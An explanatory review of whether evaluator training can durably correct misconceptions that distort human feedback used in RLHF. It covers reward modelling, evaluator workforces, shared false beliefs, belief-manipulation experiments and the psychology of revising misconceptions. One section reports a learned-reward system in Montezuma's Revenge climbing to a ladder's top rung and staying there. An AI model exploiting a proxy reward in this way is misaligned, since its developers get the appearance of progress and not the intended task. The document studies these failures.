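# Can training durably correct the misconceptions that distort human feedback on AI?

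## Human feedback and the false beliefs that can distort it

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements of what an AI system does, such as which of two answers is better, whether a reply is harmful or whether a claim is correct. Developers use these judgements to train and test systems. The people who give them are called annotators, labellers or raters, among other names, and "evaluator" is a general term for all of them.

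An evaluator with a false belief about the subject of an answer, or about how the AI works, can rate a good answer too low or a bad one too high, and experiments on evaluators suggest that beliefs do change feedback in this way. An obvious remedy is to teach evaluators better before they start. But few researchers have followed AI evaluators over time, so it is harder to tell whether a short lesson removes a false belief, how long the correction lasts, and whether it extends to judgements the lesson did not cover. Most of the evidence comes from students with wrong ideas about physics, adults who believed a false news story, and examiners and clinicians learning to score alike, so how well it applies to AI evaluators is mostly a matter of inference.

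### How feedback becomes training

The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only been trained to predict text tends to reproduce whatever its data contained, including harmful material. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps by which RLHF changes such a model. First, evaluators rank several outputs by some criterion. Second, if more than one person ranked the same outputs, developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, they use the result to build a reward model, a learned function that predicts which behaviour evaluators would rate higher. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

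The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on several language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The evaluator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. An evaluator who thought Zuma was still president would probably have chosen the other answer, and the dataset would have recorded that choice in the same form.

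The usual reward model gives each output a score, r, and assumes that the chance of an evaluator preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a textbook that happens to share the survey's title), gives the logistic formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

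Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To fit the model, developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it to make the evaluators' recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the average of −log P over all those choices. A choice that the model gave a probability of 88% adds 0.13 to the total, while one it gave 12% adds 2.13, so the choices the model predicts worst influence the fit most.

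The formula has no term for whether an answer is true or why the evaluator chose it. Lambert describes the reward model as a proxy, and in the last step developers optimise the system against it. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the system on the comparisons themselves, but this does not correct the evaluator's error.

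### Who the evaluators are

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most model providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. Developers commonly buy the data from vendors. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first weeks are used for calibration, and a larger share of the early batches is discarded. Professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that one vendor, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or a little over $130 each. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the wider workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want a second income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.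 They do much more than compare answers. Many are experts in some field, but a lawyer who rates a medical answer is a layperson for that task and may hold any of a layperson's beliefs about medicine.

AI models now do some of the grading, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on the comparisons that different budgets could buy, pricing human-labelled ones at $1.30 each and AI-labelled ones at one or two cents. On helpfulness, the AI-labelled data matched or beat every human source at budgets up to $1,000. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models overtook the best result from AI labels on helpfulness, but none did on summarising text. An AI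 judge scored all the results, so any bias it shared with the labelling model would have favoured the AI-labelled data.

The team checked that judge against two people, both of whom co-wrote the paper, on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and the other 76%. On summaries, the two people agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and the judge agreed with one 78% of the time and the other 66%. This is a small check, and agreement with people doesn't show that the judge is right if those people share a mistake.

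Anthropic uses both human and AI graders for its Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as tasks for crowd workers, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data in the training text. To test Claude Sonnet 5.5 for political even-handedness, Anthropic (2026) had another Claude model grade the answers to 1,350 pairs of requests. An AI model also reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for misleading behaviour. Outsiders do not know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI.

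Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI data is low in noise and high in bias. A widespread false belief is an exception because it biases the human data. Using AI graders may not avoid this bias, because they learned from human text and often from human ratings, and may repeat the same mistake more consistently than people do.

### What counts as a misconception

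A misconception is a specific, fairly stable false belief that pushes a person's judgements in a predictable direction. Suppose an AI system correctly tells a parent that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine does not cause autism, and recommends the vaccine. An evaluator who believes the vaccine causes autism will mark the answer down. They will probably do so again next month, and will mark down other answers that rely on the same fact. Researchers can state the belief in a sentence, show that it is false and predict which answers it will lead evaluators to underrate.

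Other evaluators might give the same low mark for reasons that need a different remedy. One might have clicked the wrong button, a random error that would probably disappear on a second try. Another might have known nothing about the vaccine and guessed. A sentence of information can fill that gap, since there is no rival belief to dislodge. A third might prefer long answers and have marked this one down for being short. Lambert lists a preference for length among the common biases in preference data, along with undue weight on an answer's opening words and a liking for flattery. These general biases affect ratings on every subject and involve no claim about vaccines. The distinction between bias and false belief is not perfectly sharp, however, because someone who is convinced that longer answers are more accurate, on a task where they are not, holds a false belief that a trainer could name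 and correct.

False beliefs are harder to separate from values. An evaluator may accept that the vaccine is safe and still reject an answer recommending it, because manufacturers grow the rubella component in cells descended from an aborted foetus. That is true, so the evaluator has made no factual error, and teaching them immunology would not answer the objection. Another evaluator may object on moral grounds because they falsely believe that the vaccine contains foetal tissue. Correcting that belief might change the rating, or the evaluator might still object to the cell line. A trainer can find out only by correcting the belief and asking for the rating again, and an unchanged rating would not prove that the correction failed.

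The definition covers false beliefs regardless of how they arose. Someone who last followed South African news in 2017 would still think Zuma is president, which was true then. That belief counts because it is specific, now false, and could decide which of two responses the person prefers. It may well be easier to correct than a false belief about vaccines that the person has defended in arguments. False beliefs about the AI also count. An evaluator who thinks a chatbot copies every answer from a checked database has a reason to trust an invented citation.

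### Answers with no settled view behind them

Some evaluators have no view until the question comes up, so their feedback expresses neither a misconception nor a sound judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such answers in two datasets where the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once, on a scale of 0 to 100. They counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version of the same request.

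To explain the inconsistency, the team examined the 44 PRISM cases in which someone had rated the same exchange twice with clearly different results. They classed 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes, where the person had no preference to report, and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. Four looked like misreadings or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The 57% is a share of ratings already found to be inconsistent, so it does not describe annotation in general. The classification also depended partly on the content of the exchange. For example, the team classed inconsistent ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people nothing to hold a view about.

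The instability affected the aggregate results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent evaluators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent ones, and excluding highly inconsistent evaluators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation, because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering out inconsistent evaluators improves a reward model.

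When an evaluator made up an answer on the spot, there is no misconception to remove, and a lesson would be supplying a view for the first time. Where there is a misconception, consistency checks will not find it. Ghafouri and colleagues expect a genuine preference to stay stable over time, survive rewording, fit with related attitudes and predict behaviour. A firm belief that vaccines cause autism can meet all four criteria, and their scheme would then accept the resulting ratings as usable training data. They note a similar problem with an evaluator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and so looks perfectly reliable. Detecting a misconception requires comparing an evaluator's answers with something besides that evaluator's other answers.

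### Why more evaluators may not help

Other evaluators seem the natural comparison, but a larger group of them is not always more accurate. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that when voters judge independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less likely to reach it if each is more likely to be wrong.

When 101 evaluators choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, the majority is wrong if at least 51 of them err. If each has an independent 30% chance of error, about 30 will err on average, and the majority will be wrong about once in 77,000 questions. If each instead has a 60% chance of holding the same false belief, and everyone who holds it chooses the incorrect answer, about 61 will err on average, and the majority will be wrong 98% of the time.

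| Number of evaluators | Majority wrong, 30% chance of error each | Majority wrong, 60% chance of sharing the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | about 0.001% | 98% |

Slips and guesses alone cannot produce the right-hand column. A person who knows nothing and guesses between two answers is right half the time. For most of a group to be wrong, something has to bias its members towards the wrong answer, as a shared misconception does.

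A false belief that only a minority holds can still distort feedback, because panels are usually small. If 30% of the workforce holds it, a random panel of three reaches the wrong verdict on 22% of the questions it affects. Panels that a vendor recruits from one country or one profession may do worse if the belief is more common there.

Skipping the vote and fitting the reward model to every individual choice does not solve the problem. If 60% of the choices favour the incorrect answer, the logistic formula fits them best when that answer scores 0.41 points higher, since the natural logarithm of 60/40 is 0.41. More data of the same kind only makes that estimate more precise. High agreement between evaluators can also mislead, because people who have all heard the same myth will tend to agree. If 90% of evaluators share the belief, two of them picked at random will agree 82% of the time, slightly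 more often than the two people in the check by Banerjee and colleagues. This weakens Coyne's case for using agreement as a check on factual questions, which is that agreement suggests convergence on a real standard.

### Who may call a belief mistaken

If agreement cannot settle which beliefs are false, someone has to decide, and who should decide depends on the evaluators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, evaluators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI worked this way on InstructGPT, an early system trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them, with a soft threshold of 75%. A "mistake" in such a project is a departure from what the designers would have said. Under *evidence*, evaluators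 help to establish a fact or a community's opinion, which holds independently of the designers, so the designers may be the ones with the misconception. Under *authority*, evaluators act as a sample of the public with a right to decide, a kind of "mini-legislature". Removing people for disagreeing with the designers would destroy the independence that gives the evaluators' decision its legitimacy.

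The case for correcting evaluators is strongest when they provide evidence about facts. Coyne's example is whether an AI system has given the right dose of a medicine, and the claim about autism is also factual. Evaluators judging whether a word is offensive can be wrong about what their community thinks, but hardly about whether the word offends them. Factual correction does not apply to the objection to the vaccine's cell line.

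Coyne's example of whether an AI system should say who won the 2020 US presidential election is harder to classify, because the result is a matter of fact. Coyne assigns the question to authority because declining to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. That seems right for the decision whether to answer, but evaluators have no authority over who won. A trainer could correct their false beliefs about the result and still let them decide whether the system should answer.

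Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own process. For the vaccine answer, evaluators would be asked whether it is accurate and, separately, whether an assistant ought to give it. An evaluator who believes the myth and one who has a moral objection would then no longer produce the same data. Separate processes cost more, and somebody still has to decide how much weight each dimension gets. The split also doesn't help where experts disagree, as they do over some answers about mental health. A course that teaches one side of such a dispute as fact extends the developer's policy while presenting it as evidence. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution, and objects that it can make responsibility appear to pass from the designers to the evaluators.

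### How to tell whether a lesson worked

Suppose evaluators score 60 out of 100 on a test of facts about vaccines, take a half-hour lesson and then score 72. Some of the gain may come from having seen the test before. Researchers therefore assign people at random either to the lesson or to a control group, which gets no lesson or an unrelated one. If the control group also starts at 60 and rises to 64, the lesson accounts for 8 of the 12 points.

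Studies use different tests, so researchers convert such differences into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. With a standard deviation of 16, the 8-point difference becomes an effect size of 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person then does better than about 69% of the untrained group. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers write the effect size as d, or as g after a correction for small samples that lowers it by about 4% in a study of 20 people.

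The same 8-point difference would give an effect size of 1.0 in a group whose scores spread half as widely, and a test that repeats the wording of the lesson will usually inflate the effect size. It can also shrink over time. If the trained group scores 68 two months later and the control group is still at 64, the effect size has halved to 0.25, although the trained evaluators remain well above the 60 at which they began. These scores measure knowledge, so to learn whether the lesson improved the feedback, researchers would have to give both groups AI answers to rate.

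## Evidence that evaluators' beliefs change their feedback

*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) uses an example about a shortcut to explain how a false belief can turn into a learned preference. Suppose, in a case like the paper's, that an evaluator compares two routes planned by an AI system, a shortcut and a longer route. The shortcut is safe, but the evaluator thinks it is dangerous and chooses the longer route. Developers who see only the choice may end up training the system to prefer long routes.

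The argument has three premises: evaluators hold beliefs about how the world and the AI work, those beliefs affect their feedback, and a learning method that ignores those beliefs will treat a false belief as a preference. Few people would dispute the first premise. Researchers have tested the second in experiments with people. The evidence for the third is mostly mathematics and simulation.

### From false belief to learned preference

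Most methods of learning from feedback assume that the evaluator knows what each action leads to. Shaheen and colleagues call this the matched-dynamics assumption, where "dynamics" means the rules by which actions change a situation. The methods allow for error only as random noise around the right choice. Rejecting the shortcut every time doesn't look like random noise, so the only explanation left is that the evaluator dislikes shortcuts.

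*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes an example in which a false belief changes a person's feedback. The person wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly, and compares two short clips of its movements. The grid has a wall on its left edge, but the person believes that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, and so prefers the clip in which the robot moves left. Someone with the same goal who knew about the wall would prefer the other clip.

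Suppose the person judges each move by how much worse they believe it is than the best available move. With enough choices, a learning method can recover those judgements exactly. It then looks for rewards that would justify them on the real grid, where moving left from the last cell achieves nothing. The rewards that fit include a large one for moving left, so a robot trained on them keeps walking into the wall. Collecting more choices would not help either.

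Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, found a similar failure when people gave demonstrations instead of comparisons. Standard methods could not recover a user's goal if the user had a wrong idea of how the system moved. Both teams propose algorithms that estimate people's beliefs as well as their goals. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, warn that evaluators may also misunderstand what the AI itself did when the task is complex.

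### Changing beliefs about the world

Shaheen and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect feedback in a randomised experiment with 211 people, mostly undergraduates at Arizona State University. Participants helped an elf called Elfie plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes presented as cliffs. Walking along the cliff edge is quicker, but on slippery ground Elfie might fall in, so a longer route is better. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they could not learn from the game whether the ground was slippery.

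Each participant played with pictures of either dry grass or ice, chosen at random. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the edge, and drew a route of their own. Half then received a message describing the ground as stable and the edges as completely safe, while the others received one describing extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone again rated the risk of slipping, then gave three types of feedback, with five scored rounds of each. They chose between two routes, corrected a planned route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles that stopped Elfie and forced a new plan. The researchers scored the feedback by how closely the routes resembled the best ones for slippery ground, as opposed to stable ground, so a higher score meant more caution.

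The message might have changed the feedback by changing what people believed about the ground, or in some other way. The researchers used mediation analysis to separate the two. They estimated how much the message changed the slip ratings and, among people who had read the same message, how much more cautious the feedback was from those with higher slip ratings. The product of these two estimates is the *indirect effect*, the part of the change in feedback due to the change in belief. The rest is the *direct effect*.

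| Effect of the safe message compared with the danger message, in standard deviations | Grass pictures | Ice pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perceived risk of slipping | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Extra caution in feedback for each unit of perceived risk | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect on caution (95% interval) | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect on caution | −0.475 | −0.662 |

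With the grass pictures, people who read the safe message rated the edge 1.326 standard deviations less risky than those who read the danger message. The message's indirect effect, meaning the part that worked through this belief, made their feedback 0.593 standard deviations less cautious. Neither interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) includes zero. The indirect effect looks larger with grass than with ice, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

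The team found no sign that the pattern depended on the type of feedback, but with only about a hundred people for each set of pictures, they could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result gives developers little reason to expect that asking for corrections instead of comparisons would avoid the problem.

The direct effect was also large, at about 44% of the total effect with grass and 67% with ice, so the messages changed feedback in ways that the slip rating did not capture. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted and chosen routes to match. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling people which route to take. But one message began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", and both come close to telling people how to play.

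Crude measurement could also explain part of the direct effect. A single rating from 1 to 5 does not record how sure people are or how bad they think a fall would be. If the message changed either of these, and that changed the feedback, the analysis would count the effect as direct. The researchers also suggest that people may have found it harder to plan on dangerous ground.

The estimated indirect effect might also be too high. The team assigned the messages at random, but people chose their own slip ratings. Someone who read the message carefully would be more likely both to give the expected rating and to pick the expected route, so the analysis would attribute some of the effect of careful reading to the belief. The team adjusted for each person's first rating and first route, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The experiment firmly establishes that the message changed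 the feedback. It is less certain that between a third and somewhat over half of that change went through the measured belief.

Strictly speaking, no participant held a false belief, because Elfie never took a step and the ground had no true condition to be wrong about. The team also did not train a system on the feedback. The conclusion that such feedback would produce a badly trained AI still depends on arguments like the one about the grid and the wall.

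### Changing beliefs about the AI

Evaluators can also be wrong about what an AI system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that never makes a mistake, but it could be fatal for one that still drifts a little after training. An evaluator who assumes that training will produce a perfect driver may therefore recommend the cliff road for a car that is likely to fall off it.

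The team used videos from a driving simulator to test whether such assumptions matter. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that left less room for error, such as overtaking a slow car, and the other showed more cautious driving.

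Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people, kept 146 after checks on attention and data quality, and dropped eight of those at random to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, after a correction for comparing three groups). A difference this large would be unusual if the videos had no effect. Cliff's delta, a measure of how far two groups' answers overlap, was 0.31. This means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Ignoring ties, the odds are roughly two to one. They describe the effect as small.

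Neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no introductory video (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the safe one), whose answers fell between those of the other two groups. The experiment found a difference only between two opposite videos, but a trainer has to choose between showing evaluators something and showing them nothing. With 46 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of one video alone, so it doesn't show that the videos had no effect.

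The evidence that the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car is also indirect. After the video, participants wrote down which skills the car should learn, and the researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rate how safe each comment made the car sound. Comments from the crash group scored lower. But the researchers did not run a mediation analysis, so the crash video may also have worked by making people more nervous about driving in general. They also removed 44% of participants after the videos, then used only answers given with extreme confidence. If the crash video affected who was removed or who felt confident, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

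### What a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues also worked out how much harm a mistaken evaluator could do in a simplified setting. They compare a system trained on the mistaken evaluator's preferences with the best system that anyone could have produced by labelling the same comparisons. Performance means expected return, the total reward a system can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. The result is a limit on the loss:

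loss in expected return ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ (delta) is the size of the evaluator's error about the value of one action in one situation. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. When γ is 0.9, each step counts 90% as much as the one before, and the weights of all the steps add up to 10. If the evaluator overrates the cliff road by 2 points, the loss is at most 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 points. When γ is 0.99, the limit rises to 200.

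The actual loss may be much smaller. If the inland road is really worth 3 points more than the cliff road, an evaluator who overrates the cliff road by 2 will still choose correctly, and nothing is lost. The loss can approach 20 only if the system faces the same choice at almost every step. A tighter version of the formula multiplies the limit by the share of time the system spends in that situation, with later steps again counting for less. If the share is 5%, the limit falls from 20 points to 1. So a false belief about a common situation may deserve correction before a larger error about a rare one.

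The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the evaluator compares single steps and chooses by what they believe, with no random slips. It also assumes that training produces a system that follows every one of these preferences and stores what it learns about each situation separately. When there are several errors, Dandekar and colleagues replace δ with the largest one, which is safe only if the errors concern different situations. If an evaluator overrates a bad action and underrates the best one in the same situation, the two errors can add up.

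The assumption that situations are separate does not hold for chatbots. Training a language model on one answer also changes its other answers, so an error about one fact might spread to related questions. The team has not derived a limit for that case. The formula is better for showing what the damage depends on than for predicting how much a real system would lose.

The team also simulated a system that crossed a small grid with cliffs and made some of its moves at random. Simulated evaluators chose between its paths based on how many random moves they assumed it would make.

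| Share of moves made at random | Return when evaluators assumed the true share | Return when evaluators assumed no random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 3.11 |
| 30% | −3.70 | −4.07 |
| 50% | −7.36 | −8.45 |

More accurate beliefs usually helped in this simulation, but not always. When the system was clumsy, evaluators who assumed it had perfect control taught it to walk too close to the cliffs. But when 10% of its moves were random, the evaluators who wrongly assumed perfect control produced the better system, by a margin well beyond the statistical error.

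### Correct beliefs can distort rewards too

People often choose something because of what they expect it to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is her reason, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that has learned to reward vegetables for their own sake would cook more of them.

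The team proved that a common way of learning rewards can mistake every useful means for an end. This happens when people compare single steps and take into account everything they expect to follow, but the method assumes they care only about what the clip shows. The reward it learns then equals the expected future benefit, apart from a constant. The error occurs even though the people in this proof have correct beliefs.

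A small mistake of this kind can ruin the result. For example, a system might need about 100 steps of waiting to reach a goal worth 100 points, and lose 1 point for every step it spends at a halfway point. Returning to the goal as often as possible earns it about 1 point per step. But if the learned reward gives 5 points for each step at the halfway point, because people are pleased to see the system get there, the trained system stays there instead of going on to the goal. By the true reward, it then loses a point at every step.

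Marklund and colleagues point to a real case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. A system trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The team's proof about small mistakes covers only their simple example, which depends on a valuable goal that the system can rarely revisit and a worthless halfway point where it can stay.

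This limits what any lesson for evaluators can achieve. If Alice wrongly believed that vegetables would cure her asthma, a trainer could correct her, and her choices might change. If she rightly believes they are good for her, there is nothing to correct, but the assistant may still learn that she enjoys them. To fix that, developers would need to change the learning method or the questions they ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead try to bring people's choices into line with what the method assumes.

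### From planted beliefs to old misconceptions

In the experiments with Elfie and the car, a few lines of text or one video changed people's feedback. This doesn't show that short training corrects misconceptions people already hold, because the researchers had created the beliefs only minutes earlier. Nobody arrived with an opinion about Elfie's cliffs. Shaheen and colleagues came closest to testing a correction with the participants whose message contradicted the pictures, such as those who saw ice and then read that the ground was stable, but that belief also came from a picture they had seen shortly before. The researchers describe their messages as drastic and expect real misconceptions to be subtler.

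Neither team tested people again later. Elfie's whole game took 25 minutes on average, so it can't show how people would have responded the following week. The teams also didn't ask people to judge a factual claim or an answer from a language model. An evaluator who believes that the MMR vaccine causes autism may have held that view for years and have friends who share it. The experiments suggest that the belief will affect this person's ratings, but they provide little evidence about how hard the belief would be to change.

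*Bias in the Loop* (2025) provides some evidence on views that evaluators already held. In its experiment, people checked labels suggested by an AI, and their existing attitudes towards AI were related to how they responded to the suggestions, even though the task had objectively correct answers. This is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment would provide, because more than half of the annotators had not taken the attitude survey, and people who like AI may differ from people who distrust it in many other ways. An attitude is also not the same as a misconception. There was no sign that people formed a strong and lasting impression of the AI's accuracy from the start of the task, which is some reason to doubt that a brief demonstration will fix evaluators' expectations.

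Dandekar and colleagues nevertheless recommend showing evaluators how the current system behaves, and doing so again as training changes the system. They add that the examples must be representative, because a developer could use the same method to hide a system's failures and steer the ratings. Shaheen and colleagues are less confident that watching a system will correct false beliefs. An evaluator who thinks the shortcut is dangerous may keep stopping the system before it gets there, and so never see that the shortcut is safe. Even if the system takes the shortcut without harm, the evaluator can attribute this to luck.

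## What correction does to a misconception in memory

If a lesson does convince the evaluator that the shortcut is safe, the old belief may be gone, or it may remain in memory but usually be overridden by the new one. Either way, the evaluator would probably do equally well on a test at the end of the lesson. The difference would matter later, when the evaluator is in a hurry or reads something that brings the old belief to mind. Psychologists have studied this question mostly with students and scientists judging statements about nature.

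### Accounts of how people change their minds

The education researcher George Posner and colleagues proposed in 1982 that people give up an idea when they become dissatisfied with it. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of scientists who abandon a theory after new evidence undermines it. People who have changed their minds in this way should have little reason to return to the old idea. If they do, perhaps they were never dissatisfied with it and had only learned what to write on a test.

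The psychologist Michelene Chi traces the most stubborn misconceptions to a concept that people have put in the wrong category. Many students, for example, think of heat as a substance that flows in and out of objects, when it is a process. A teacher who corrects one statement, such as "coats produce heat", doesn't change the category, so the student will probably make a similar mistake about the next object. Moving heat into the right category should end all such mistakes. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) point out in *Ghosts of Theories Past* that accounts of this kind imply that people should then be unable to return to the old way of thinking, because its concepts no longer exist.

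Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, doubts that there is a single wrong theory to replace. In his view, intuition consists of loose fragments that are each right in some situations. One such fragment, "closer is warmer", is true of a stove. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) suggests that such experiences reinforce the common belief that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. A lesson can teach people where the fragment doesn't apply, but they will still need it for stoves. If he is right, relapse should be most likely when a question resembles one where the fragment works.

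The Knowledge Revision Components framework, which Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien developed to explain learning from texts, predicts relapse most directly. It assumes that information stays in long-term memory. A text can bring a misconception and the correct account to mind together. From then on the two compete, and the one that comes to mind more strongly determines the answer. Butterfuss and Kendeou (2021), in *KReC-MD*, therefore define revision as a gradual reduction in how strongly the misconception comes to mind. The framework predicts that people will relapse whenever the correct account is the weaker of the two, for example because they haven't used it for months.

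### Statements that contradict intuition

If learning science replaces the old idea, people who know the science should find statements that contradict their childhood beliefs no harder to judge than statements that agree with them. Shtulman and Valcarcel tested this by asking 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. The statements covered ten subjects, including astronomy, evolution and fractions. Science and intuition agree on half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". Each half contained as many true statements as false ones, so a habit of answering "true" would not have helped.

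Averaged over the ten subjects, the students were right about 84% of the time when science and intuition agreed and 63% of the time when they conflicted. They were also slower on the conflicting statements in every subject, by 0.1 seconds (inheritance) to 0.6 seconds (fractions), although in two subjects the difference could have been due to chance. The better-known version of the study, *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2012), covered 50 concepts and, according to Scientific American, tested 150 students. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) reports that signs of conflict appeared for 86% of those concepts.

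The errors are weaker evidence than the delays. On the conflicting statements about evolution and mechanics, the 65 students scored 47% and 50%, no better than guessing. Many of them had probably never learned the science, so they had no corrected belief to relapse from. The delays, however, remained when the researchers counted only correct answers, and were then statistically clear in nine of the ten subject areas.

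Even so, some of the delay could have a more ordinary explanation, because the researchers matched statements by what they claimed but not by the thing they described. "Coral is alive" may take longer than "Fish are alive" partly because people seldom think about coral. The paper also reports a longer delay in subjects that people learn later in life, which might suggest that old ideas fade with time. But the average times it lists for each subject show the opposite (0.30 seconds for the later subjects and 0.38 for the earlier ones), so that result is not safe to use.

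### Whether expertise removes the old idea

Shtulman and Harrington gave the same kind of test to 104 students and to 48 older adults, who included ten science professors. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues tested 25 people with physics doctorates on a different set of statements about physics and biology.

| People tested | Accuracy lost when science and intuition conflict | Extra time taken |
|---|---|---|
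| Students (Shtulman and Harrington) | 18 points | 0.36 seconds |
| Older adults who were not professors | 20 points | 0.72 seconds |
| Humanities professors | 13 points | 0.82 seconds |
| Science professors | 9 points | 0.46 seconds |
| Physicists judging physics (Allaire-Duquette and colleagues) | 16 points | 0.64 seconds |
| Physicists judging biology | 13 points | 0.27 seconds |

When science and intuition conflicted, science professors lost less accuracy than their peers but were still slower. Their delay was not clearly different from that of the other older adults, though the study included only ten professors and could easily have missed a real difference. Most of the statements, which ranged from optics to illness, were also outside the professors' own fields, so the physicists are a better test of expertise. They judged physics statements correctly 96% of the time when intuition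 agreed with the science and 81% when it did not. Conflict delayed them more in physics than in biology, but the team had not matched the statements across the two fields, so this doesn't mean that expertise makes the conflict worse.

The physicists judged the statements in a brain scanner that tracked blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. Conflicting statements produced more activity in frontal areas that are also active when people hold back a habitual response. The team took this as a sign that experts suppress the naive idea. But the same areas are active during many other mental tasks, so the scans cannot show which one the physicists were doing, and the team advises considerable caution.

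People's difficulty with counterintuitive statements is well established, but its mechanism remains uncertain, and later work gives more reason to doubt that suppression explains it. In *Neural and cognitive underpinnings of counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence*, Dumontheil, Brookman-Byrne and colleagues (2022) scanned 34 adolescents during science and maths problems and during tasks that required holding back a response. In their most detailed analysis, the two kinds of task shared activity only in areas towards the back of the brain that are usually associated with working memory and visual attention. In *The roles of switching and inhibition in adult counterintuitive scientific thinking*, Ellefson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the usual difficulty with counterintuitive statements in 167 adults, but the adults' ability to switch between tasks accounted for differences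 in their reasoning better than their ability to suppress a response.

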